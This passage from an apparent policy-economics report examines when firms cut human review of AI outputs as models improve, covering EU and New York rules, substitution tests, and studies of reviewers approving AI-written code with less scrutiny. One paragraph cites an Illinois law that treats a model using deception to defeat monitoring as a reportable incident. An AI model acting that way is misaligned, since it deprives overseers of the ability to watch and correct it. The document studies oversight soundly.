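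Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces on camera footage. An operator can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, the second raises detection from 60% to 84%. If each check costs $4 and 2% of matches are false, the second check is worth its cost when a false match does more than about $833 of harm. But if the second person trusts the first and catches only 10% of what the first missed, detection rises to just 64%.

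A wrongful arrest would do far more than $833 of harm. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check on the grounds that the check is disproportionate.

Operators have not yet had to comply with most of these duties. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that the delay covers most of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains both articles.

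Early preparations suggest that some firms will treat the duty as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often cite an organizational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight and assume this is enough. A chart can show that a reviewer has authority over the model, but not that the reviewer has six minutes for each case or spends them reviewing it.

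*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) criticized the draft of Article 14 on more basic grounds. AI systems often produce too many outputs for people to evaluate each one, so overseers have to rely on samples, which can miss rare harms. For example, if a serious error occurs once in 100,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. Even when people notice a problem, they may react too slowly to prevent the harm. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that oversight helps only with recurring problems, and they would rely mainly on liability instead.

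This criticism applies best to fast systems with many low-stakes outputs. A hospital can review every scan before treatment, and an employer can review every rejection before sending it, but keeping the reviewers attentive is harder.

### Escaping a rule by involving a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies that make such decisions must qualify for an exception and meet stricter transparency duties. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision, which gives companies a reason to employ reviewers. California's rules on automated decisions also depend on human involvement, so they give companies a similar reason.

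Let f be the amount per case that a firm saves by staying outside such a rule. For a firm that bears the full loss from its errors, the checking threshold becomes

threshold = (c − f) / (d × L)

If f is $2, the threshold falls from 1.33% to 0.67%. If f is $4 or more, the firm will review every case even if its model never makes a mistake. The legal saving doesn't depend on p, so a firm with a large enough f has no reason to cut review spending as its model improves.

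If a glance were enough to escape the rule, the firm would choose glances over real reviews. With f at $2, a $1 glance leaves it $1 better off per case, while a real review of the 0.5% model costs $4 and saves only $3.50, including the $2. EU guidelines are meant to prevent this. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes their warning that firms can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

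It is hard to prove that a review was a token gesture. If a model gets 2% of decisions wrong, an attentive reviewer who catches 60% of the errors changes 12 decisions in 1,000, while one who catches 10% changes two. But the attentive reviewer would also change only two if the model made a sixth as many errors. A regulator that looked only at how often reviewers overrule the model therefore couldn't distinguish careful review of an excellent model from careless review of a mediocre one. It would need to know the model's error rate or test the reviewers.

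### Workload caps and minimum crews

A workload cap limits how fast reviewers can work. The United States, for instance, caps the number of Pap smear slides that one person may screen in a day. In the running example, each reviewer has six minutes per case, which is 80 cases in an eight-hour day. If a law set 80 as the limit and the firm's volume doubled, the firm couldn't halve the time for each case. It would have to hire another 63 reviewers or, if no other law required review, leave half the cases unchecked.

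A daily cap on cases protects the time available for each one but can't make the reviewer use it. It can also keep reviews expensive after better tools arrive. The 90-second review tool described earlier made it worthwhile to check even the 0.5% model. With a cap of 80 cases a day, however, the firm would still pay a full day's wages for 80 reviews, or about $4 each, so it would leave that model unchecked.

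A minimum crew requirement sets the number of reviewers instead. If the law required the firm to keep its 63 reviewers, the firm would save nothing by rushing them, so it would not have the incentive for cursory reviews that a rule requiring approval of each case creates. The firm would have them check every case from the 0.5% model, because their wages are already committed and each review still prevents $1.50 of harm. But it would spend $4 million a year to prevent $1.5 million of harm, and bored reviewers could still lose concentration.

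US railroads and rail unions have similarly disputed whether a train with automatic train control still needs two people. Automatic control is a substitute for the second person to the extent that their job is to notice the driver's mistakes. The case for keeping the second person is stronger for work the control system can't do, such as dealing with a broken-down train.

### Review as legal cover

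Some critics of oversight requirements think that firms buy much of their human review for legal protection. Gaube and colleagues cite Ben Green, one of the best-known critics of these policies, for the point that people may sometimes be incapable of the oversight assigned to them. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how reviewers with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger when organizations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

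If this view is right, human review should change when the law changes, even if the model stays the same, and should remain when only the model improves. The formula for f shows that a rational firm could behave this way, but not how many firms do.

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a partial test. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, as DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer is covered if it does any of three things:

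- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule people or other evidence

This definition does not depend on the tool's accuracy. If two employers use the same tool, the law may apply only to the one that gives its output more weight. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole and notes that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

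Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

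In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, even though an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

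An employer may have no published audit because it doesn't use a covered tool, doesn't know about the law, or really does leave the main role to its managers. An outsider can't tell which, so a missing audit doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation. In a companion study, auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

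Some evidence suggests that the law changed how employers hire. One company in the survey had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers also avoided the tools, even without enforcement. People at these companies presumably took over some of the screening because of the law, not because the tools had become less accurate. It is unclear whether candidates benefited. No law requires employers to publish how biased their human reviewers are, so candidates can't compare them with the tools.

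New York's state comptroller found that the city barely enforced the law, in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

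If all 17 problems were real, the department had detected about 6% of them. Problems were common in these documents, so rarity can't explain the low rate. The comptroller criticized the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office. The department has accepted most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

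Local Law 144 is weakly enforced, so it provides limited evidence about whether employers use human review to escape legal requirements. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that continues all year. An employer with a 1% chance of paying that would expect to lose $5,475, less than the cost of 1,400 reviews at $4 each. An employer with many applicants would save money by ignoring the law instead of paying managers to take a larger role in hiring. The low number of audits is therefore better evidence that employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies than that they paid for human review to escape it.

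### When required review can work

Defenders of oversight requirements accept that reviewers often fail, but think that better design can prevent many of the failures. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer's presence isn't enough. In their framework, effective oversight depends on several conditions:

- reviewers have the skill and motivation for the task, and know enough about the system to recognize when to act
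- they have the power to change the result
- errors are detectable, and the system shows how uncertain it is
- the organization provides enough time and resources and makes clear who is responsible for what

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has taken a similar position. Its 2025 report, which isn't legally binding, sets out common mistaken assumptions about human oversight and practical safeguards (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

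Meeting these conditions can substantially reduce the total cost. If training and seeded test errors raised the detection rate from 10% to 60% for 50 cents a case, the total cost with the 2% model would fall from $13 to $8.50, less than the $10 cost without review. With the 0.5% model, the total would be $5.50, still more than twice the cost without review.

Reviewers may also catch problems that the firm doesn't count as errors. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as including judgments about justice and fairness, as well as spotting attempts to manipulate the system. A lender's model might predict missed payments accurately but still treat some applicants unfairly. If the firm measures only predictive accuracy, its figure for p is too low and the benefit of review is higher than the running example suggests. But Gaube and colleagues also warn that reviewers can introduce their own biases,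 so requiring human review doesn't guarantee fairer decisions.

### Testing reviewers instead of requiring their presence

A law could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors instead of requiring a minimum number of reviews. The regulator or an independent tester would measure that share by planting errors in the work under review. A firm whose reviewers only glanced at each item would fail if they missed too many of the planted errors.

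This would still force a firm with the 0.5% model to pay for reviews that aren't worth their cost. A more flexible rule would limit the share of cases that end in an uncorrected error:

p × (1 − d) ≤ 0.8%

The limit here is 0.8%, the error rate that remains when reviewers catch 60% of the 2% model's errors. A firm with a 1.2% model would have to catch a third of the errors, which would take about 2.4 minutes per case under the earlier assumptions about review time. A firm whose model has an error rate of 0.8% or less could dismiss its reviewers. The rule would let firms replace reviewers with better models without letting harm rise above its old level. In the running example, harm rose above that level when the firm stopped checking its 1.2% model.

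A regulator could check compliance by thoroughly auditing a random sample of finished cases. In 5,000 cases from the model with a 0.5% error rate, it would expect to find about 25 errors, enough to show that the true rate is below 0.8%. At an hour and $40 per case, the audit would cost $200,000, or 5% of what the firm used to spend on review.

Such a rule works only where an auditor can establish the right answer, as with a payment or a legal citation. An auditor may not be able to say who should have got a job. The rule also treats all errors alike, so a firm could meet the limit while missing the few that do the most damage. A sample of 5,000 may contain none of these, so seeded tests would have to concentrate on them.

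Small operators would be harder to test. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their true detection rate could be from about 50% to 70%. The $14,000 test with 1,000 seeded errors described earlier is more precise, but it would cost a firm with 50,000 cases a year 7% of its review budget. Regulators could pool results from several small firms that use the same model and review procedure, but the pooled score could conceal a careless firm's poor results.

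## How to detect substitution in company records

Suppose the firm in the running example replaces its 2% model with the 0.5% model, and a year later its payroll lists 31 reviewers instead of 63. The firm may have replaced oversight with model quality, but it may also have cut costs everywhere, hired a vendor to do half the reviews, or given its reviewers faster tools. To demonstrate substitution, a researcher has to show that the firm spends less time checking comparable cases because the model makes fewer errors.

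### The substitution elasticity

The substitution elasticity is the percentage change in review hours per case for each percentage change in the error rate. For large changes, economists calculate it with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new hours per case / old hours per case) / ln(new p / old p)

Hours per case is total review hours, including contractors' hours, divided by all the cases the model handles, reviewed or not. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and review time falls from six minutes per case to three, the elasticity of hours per case with respect to the error rate is ln(0.5) / ln(0.25), or 0.5.

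An elasticity of zero means review time didn't change, and an elasticity of 1 means it fell in proportion to the error rate. A negative elasticity means the firm spends more time on each case than before. At 0.5, the firm spends less time reviewing each case, but its review time per model error rises from five hours to 10.

If volume also quadruples to 4 million cases, total review hours double from 100,000 to 200,000, and the firm needs about 125 reviewers. The elasticity is still 0.5. Anyone who looked only at headcount would conclude that the better model led to more oversight, although each case gets half as much review time as before.

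The theory predicts different elasticities depending on how a firm can adjust its reviews. A firm that reviews either every case or none would keep reviewing every case as its error rate fell from 2% to 1.4%, then stop reviewing at 1.33%, where the elasticity can't be calculated because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the earlier example with adjustable review times, the best time fell from 5.5 minutes to 2.4 as the error rate fell from 2% to 1.2%, an elasticity of about 1.6. Researchers should therefore also report the share of cases reviewed and the time spent on each reviewed case.

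Researchers also need a measure of the model's error rate, p, that doesn't depend on the reviewers, because less careful reviewers record fewer errors even if the model stays the same. If a firm halved its review time and recorded errors also halved, a researcher who treated recorded errors as the error rate would calculate an elasticity of 1 even though the model hadn't improved.

### Rival explanations for a cut

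General cost cutting is the easiest alternative explanation to check. If the firm also halved its accounting department, which doesn't use the model, the upgrade probably wasn't the main reason for the cut in reviewers. Outsourcing is also easy to check if the researcher can see invoices as well as payroll. If a vendor now supplies the other 32 reviewers, hours per case haven't changed and the elasticity is zero.

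Better tools are harder to distinguish from less checking because both reduce review time. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2025) describes research on more than 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved 14% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. If reviewers sped up by the same amount when the 0.5% model arrived, time per case would fall by 12%, giving an elasticity of about 0.09 even though nobody had chosen to check less. If they sped up by 34%, as novice and low-skilled agents did, the elasticity would be about 0.21.

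Review time per case can also fall because volume grows faster than the firm hires. If the number of cases doubles and the firm can't find more reviewers, time per case halves even if the model stays the same. To separate this from the effect of a new model, a researcher could compare products that grew equally fast, only some of which got the new model. Adjusting for volume would be a mistake if the firm sent the model more cases because it had improved, since the extra cases would then be part of the model's effect.

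The cases may have become easier. Suppose half of them used to be simple and took two minutes each to review, while the other half were difficult and took 10, for an average of six minutes. If simple cases grow to 87.5% of the total, the average falls to three minutes, even though reviewers spend as long on each kind as before. The error rate would probably fall too, because models tend to get simple cases right. The elasticity therefore has to be based on comparable cases, for example by calculating it separately for each type.

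### Two standard tests for complementarity

Economists who study management practices have faced a similar problem for decades, and they usually apply one of two tests. *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) derives both from the same formula. In the adoption test, economists check whether firms that use more of one practice also use more of the other. In the performance test, they check whether the two practices together improve performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the practices are substitutes, firms that use more of one should use less of the other, and the combined effect should be smaller than that sum.

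The performance test is easy to see with the running example's total costs per case.

| Model | No review | Every case reviewed | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error rate | $10.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.5% error rate | $2.50 | $5.00 | −$2.50 |

Switching to the better model lowers the gain from review by $4.50 per case, so model quality and review are substitutes. But a researcher can calculate this only if some firms use each of the four combinations: either model, with or without review. If every firm makes the cheapest choice, those with the 2% model all review and those with the 0.5% model never do. The researcher then can't observe what review would have been worth with the better model.

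The adoption test has the opposite requirement. It works only if firms choose their models and review budgets fairly well, because random choices would show no pattern. Real firms' choices are neither perfect nor completely random, a point for which Masschelein and Moers cite Brynjolfsson and Milgrom's *Complementarity in Organizations* (2012).

Hidden differences between firms can distort the results of both tests. For example, an error might do $5,000 of harm at a bank and $100 at a retailer. The bank buys the model with a 0.5% error rate and reviews every case, because a $4 review prevents an average of $15 of harm. The retailer keeps the model with a 2% error rate and reviews nothing, because a review would prevent only $1.20. The firm with the better model checks more, so the adoption test suggests that model quality and review are complements, even though the better model would cut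 the value of a review by three-quarters at either firm.

A simplified version of Masschelein and Moers's formula shows where the mistake comes from. Let q be model quality, 1 − p, and let h be review hours per case. The benefit to a firm is

benefit = a₁ × q + a₂ × h + a₁₂ × q × h − costs

Here a₁₂ is the cross-partial derivative, which is negative for substitutes. If the cost of review is ½δh², where δ sets how fast it rises, the firm's best choice is

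h = (a₂ + a₁₂ × q) / δ

If a₂ were the same everywhere, firms with better models would check less whenever a₁₂ was negative. But a₁ and a₂ are both higher at the bank, so it buys the better model and also checks more. The bias can also go the other way. A company with excellent engineers and poor managers might get a lot from its models and little from its reviewers, so it would look as if it had substituted one for the other.

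Athey and Stern (1998) show in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how these hidden returns are correlated. Several common tests can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

Masschelein and Moers compared the tests on simulated samples of 300 firms. The performance test too often found a link that didn't exist, and it was worse at finding real ones when firms chose well. The adoption test did better on both counts and was less affected by hidden differences. Masschelein and Moers recommend the adoption test for most studies of existing firms, with controls for anything that affects both practices. In the example of the bank and the retailer, the most important control would be L, the loss per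 error.

The date to use for AI is also important: it should be when the new model starts handling cases, not when the organization buys it. *Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2012) applied both tests to 189 firms that used personnel-management software, performance pay and staff analytics. Productivity rose when the software went live but not when the firms bought it, sometimes years earlier. This helped rule out the possibility that firms bought the software because they were already becoming more productive.

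However, a short study can miss a real relationship. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that a firm may upgrade two strongly complementary inputs at different times if each upgrade has a fixed cost. For example, a firm might install a better model this year and retrain its reviewers next year. Staff cuts can also lag because vendor contracts and notice periods have to run out. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a study of computers and reorganization at work, reports that its results may capture only short-run effects.

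### Designs that could separate the explanations

Athey and Stern propose finding something that changes a firm's use of one practice but is unrelated to its hidden returns. Hong, Kueng and Yang's *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay* uses differences between Canadian regions in how steeply income tax rises with earnings. Where the tax takes more of a large bonus, performance pay is less attractive, for reasons that have little to do with how a firm divides up decisions.

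Model releases could serve the same purpose, because developers set the dates and most operators can't influence them. Suppose the error rate of one supplier's model falls from 2% to 0.5% in March, and a rival's model makes the same improvement in September. Between those dates, review time falls from six minutes to three at the first supplier's customers, and from six to five at the rival's. The fall at the rival's customers shows how much review time would probably have fallen anyway because of cost cutting or general improvements in tools. After allowing for this, the first group's review time has fallen by 40% rather than 50%, and the elasticity is about 0.37 rather than 0.5.

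This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which researchers can partly check by looking at the months before March. Another difficulty is that a new model may also help reviewers work faster, in which case the release changes c as well as p. A firm could get a cleaner answer from an experiment in which it gives the new model to half of its review teams, chosen at random, six months before the others, and lets supervisors set staffing as they normally would.

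Changes in the law could alter the amount of review rather than the quality of the model. The EU's delayed duties for high-risk AI apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, eight months before they apply to systems built into products. If the duties make operators of stand-alone systems review more, researchers could test whether those operators also become less willing to pay for better models. They should if review and model quality are substitutes, because a better model saves less when reviewers already catch some of its errors. However, the AI Act sets no general minimum for review hours, so the change may be too small to detect.

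Researchers could use insurance exclusions to test whether firms respond to the share of losses they bear themselves. If an insurer added an AI exclusion as policies came up for renewal, some customers would lose cover in January and others in July. In the earlier example, a firm with the 2% model resumed checking once it lost cover. Researchers could see whether real firms start reviewing in the month they lose cover, even though their models haven't changed.

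None of these designs measures how carefully people review, so they work best with seeded test errors. If review time halves and reviewers still catch 60% of the seeded errors, they have probably become more productive, but if they catch fewer, the firm is checking less. A firm can also lose oversight without cutting spending. If review time stays at six minutes while detection falls from 60% to 30% after the upgrade, the elasticity of hours is zero, but the same formula applied to detection gives 0.5.

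The researcher should draw the seeded errors from the same pool before and after the upgrade, because otherwise a change in their difficulty would look like a change in reviewers' attention. The seeded errors should also be rare, because a 5% seeding rate might keep reviewers alert enough to prevent the decline that the researcher wants to measure. Adding 1,000 errors to a million cases raises the share of errors that reviewers face only from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

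### What each source of data can show

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Reviewers' hours, pay and departure dates | Vendors' staff, attention |
| Job postings | Plans to hire and the skills wanted | Departures, vacancies that stay empty |
| Review logs | Time each case was open, changes made | Attention, errors that nobody caught |
| EU content moderation reports | Employees, contractors, automated decisions, model accuracy | Hours per case, reviewers' detection rate |
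| Insurers' files | Safeguards that customers declare, paid claims | Harm that leads to no claim |
| Illinois incident reports | Dates and brief descriptions of very serious incidents | Ordinary errors, review staffing |
| Illinois audits | Large developers' compliance and internal controls | Operators, hours, detection rates |

Payroll records are most useful for firms with dedicated reviewers. They wouldn't reveal a change in oversight at the Norwegian newspaper described earlier, where reporters check AI summaries of their own stories. Job postings are easier for outsiders to get, but a firm can shrink its review team without posting anything, by not replacing people who leave.

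Review logs are the closest records to the data needed to estimate the elasticity, since they can show both the share of cases reviewed and the time spent on each. But the logged time may overstate the actual review time, because a case can stay open on a reviewer's screen during lunch. Most companies also keep these logs private, although public software projects show who reviewed each change.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, requires the largest online platforms to publish reports on their content moderation twice a year. The templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) ask for moderators in full-time equivalents and list employees separately from contractors, so a shift to contractors should be visible. Platforms also have to report the number of decisions made entirely by machine and break down staffing and model accuracy by language.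 In principle, a researcher could test whether a platform cuts moderators most in the languages where its models improve most.

The first reports in this format, for the second half of 2025, weren't good enough for that. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and found problems at all of them. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down accuracy by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language.

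The accuracy figures can't be used in place of 1 − p either. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, but its recall, the share of violating content its systems catch, was 52%. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and a recall of 0.15% for users' content. When most posts break no rules, accuracy can be high even if recall is low, as in the earlier example of breast cancer screening.

Even the number of cases is uncertain. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms. The EU's database of individual decisions should match that figure, but it contained about 170,000. With the same staff hours, the two numbers would give hours per case that differ by a factor of about 175. Neither number includes posts that moderators examined and left up.

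Insurers' files could connect safeguards to losses, which few other sources do. But insurers can't easily see how carefully people review, and many errors never lead to a paid claim.

Illinois will produce two new kinds of record, both about developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model's use of deception to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. None of the $500 errors in the running example would qualify. The reports need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and they are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish only combined, anonymous information about them, starting by January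 2029.

Illinois's annual independent audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. No other state requires such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will examine a developer's internal controls and assess whether it has complied with the law, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. They may describe how people oversee the developer's own use of its models, but the law doesn't require them to count reviewers or measure what reviewers catch. Developers can also redact trade secrets from the published reports.

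Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue limit, but there are probably too few of them for a useful test. The law's requirement that developers publish each new model's release date may be more helpful for research on substitution.

### Which results would support which position

A positive elasticity that survives these comparisons would show that firms treat better models as a substitute for checking, but not that they are right to do so. To support the case for checking less, researchers would also have to find that firms cut reviews where p × d × L had fallen below c and kept them elsewhere. Researchers could estimate p and d from audits and seeded errors, but L has to include losses that the firm doesn't pay.

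If the critics are right, firms that bear less of the harm will cut human checking sooner as models improve. Suppose two firms' models improve from a 3% error rate to 1.5%, and one firm pays for all the harm while the other pays half. Both have reason to check at 3%. At 1.5%, only the firm that pays half would stop, because checking is worthwhile for it only above 2.67%, compared with 1.33% for the other firm. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors while working the same hours, that would support the critics' other argument, that reviewers stop paying attention.

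A rise in total hours, as in the example where volume quadruples, would support the prediction that better models lead to more spending on oversight, but each review could still have become less valuable. Stronger evidence that better models need more oversight would be a negative elasticity for cases of the same type with the same stakes, or a performance test in which reviews prevent more harm per case after the model improves.

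If review hours change when the law changes but not when new models arrive, that would support the view that firms buy review mainly for legal protection. An elasticity near zero is ambiguous by itself, because the firm may want legal protection, may still be tied to a vendor contract, or may have a model that remains above its checking threshold. Following the firm until the contract ends would test the second explanation, and comparing p with c / (d × s × L), where s is the share of losses the firm pays, would test the third.

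## What code review records show

Software is the best-recorded case for testing these explanations. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, a person or an AI agent submits each proposed change as a pull request. Reviewers can approve it, ask for changes or only comment before the project merges it into its code. GitHub records who reviewed each change, when, what they decided and what they wrote. It doesn't record how closely they read the code or which faults they missed, so researchers can't see what share of faults reviewers catch.

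### Reviewers who approve more with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people become less strict as they review more AI-written code. They used seven months of public records from 2025, covering changes that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to fairly popular projects. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes and put their 11,429 reviews in chronological order.

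| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. Approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to changes waiting in a queue rather than to slower reading.

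They also tested three other explanations. The first was that approval rose over time for everyone. For 343 of the reviewers, they estimated the separate effects of experience and the date, and only experience clearly mattered. The second was that later changes were easier, but the median size of a change stayed flat. The third was that reviewers had become more lenient about all code. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human-written changes in the same projects. By June, their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' changes than for human-written ones.

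These checks are weaker than they look. Reviewers gain experience over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of the date. The comparison with human-written code makes general leniency unlikely, but the same pattern would appear if the agents improved and human programmers didn't. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the quality of the agents' code.

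They see the fall in comments as the best evidence of habit, because they think reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed stable wrote about as many as before. But the number of comments mainly reflects how many problems reviewers raise, and even an attentive reviewer has less to comment on when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

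Reviewers may also have become better at using the agents. Some reviewers also direct the agent's work, so with practice they might give it clearer instructions and get better code back. The higher approval rate would then be justified, and this would be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that approval rose with experience rather than with the date.

### Review rates in AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers to find out whether they understand the work they have approved. As evidence that human attention is declining, the paper analyzes 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

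Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of regular contributors instead of number of changes. In April 2026, for example, the review rates weighted by changes were 70.4% for AI-written changes and 78.5% for the rest. Weighted by contributors, they were 78.0% and 77.5%.

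Overall review rates can differ even if every project treats AI-written code the same as other code. Suppose one project reviews 50% of its changes and another reviews 90%. If 60% of the AI-written changes and 25% of the others are in the first project, the overall review rate is 66% for AI-written changes and 80% for the others. The 8.1-point gap therefore probably has more to do with which projects merge a lot of AI-written code than with reviewers' attitude to it.

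Human review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters studied. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the later rate was about 40%. The accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume, so some may use ordinary automation rather than AI.

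By June 2026, reviewers were also writing fewer comments per thousand lines, at 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-written changes and 46% for other changes. The second group probably includes some AI-written code, because many AI tools leave no trace. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code. If all reviewed code grew at that rate, reviewers wrote about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more.

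### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double each engineer's merged changes within a year. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

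The company handled 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table converts these shares into approximate numbers of changes for every 100 that the company handled before the target.

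| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without human review rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem more likely to have run out of time than to have stopped caring, because they each still examined as many changes closely enough to comment on them.

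AI-written code got at least as much human scrutiny as other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, changes labeled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The decline in human review therefore affected both AI-labeled changes and others.

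The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks. If these measures are a good guide to errors that got past review, they have at least two possible explanations. The AI reviewers might have caught the errors that people no longer caught, or the code might have improved enough to offset weaker checking. For example, if review caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, a drop in the error rate from 2% to 1.14% would keep the share of changes with a missed error at 0.8%.

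He and colleagues caution that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, security incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Reverts also require someone to notice the problem, which is less likely if fewer people read the code. Even if the error rate stays constant, total errors rise when volume triples.

The company's experience is weak evidence about whether better models replace human checking. Three major versions of Anthropic's Claude models came out during the study, but the usage logs don't record which model each developer used. He et al. tested whether AI users' output rose more than other developers' after each release and found no clear effect. However, only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use after the last release, and the test measured output rather than review. The company also changed its review policy and began sending some code changes through AI review and automatic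 approval. A second AI system therefore took over part of the reviewers' work, which could have happened even if the model writing the code hadn't improved.

### From approving each step to watching for trouble

People also oversee coding agents while the agents are working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for the whole session about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

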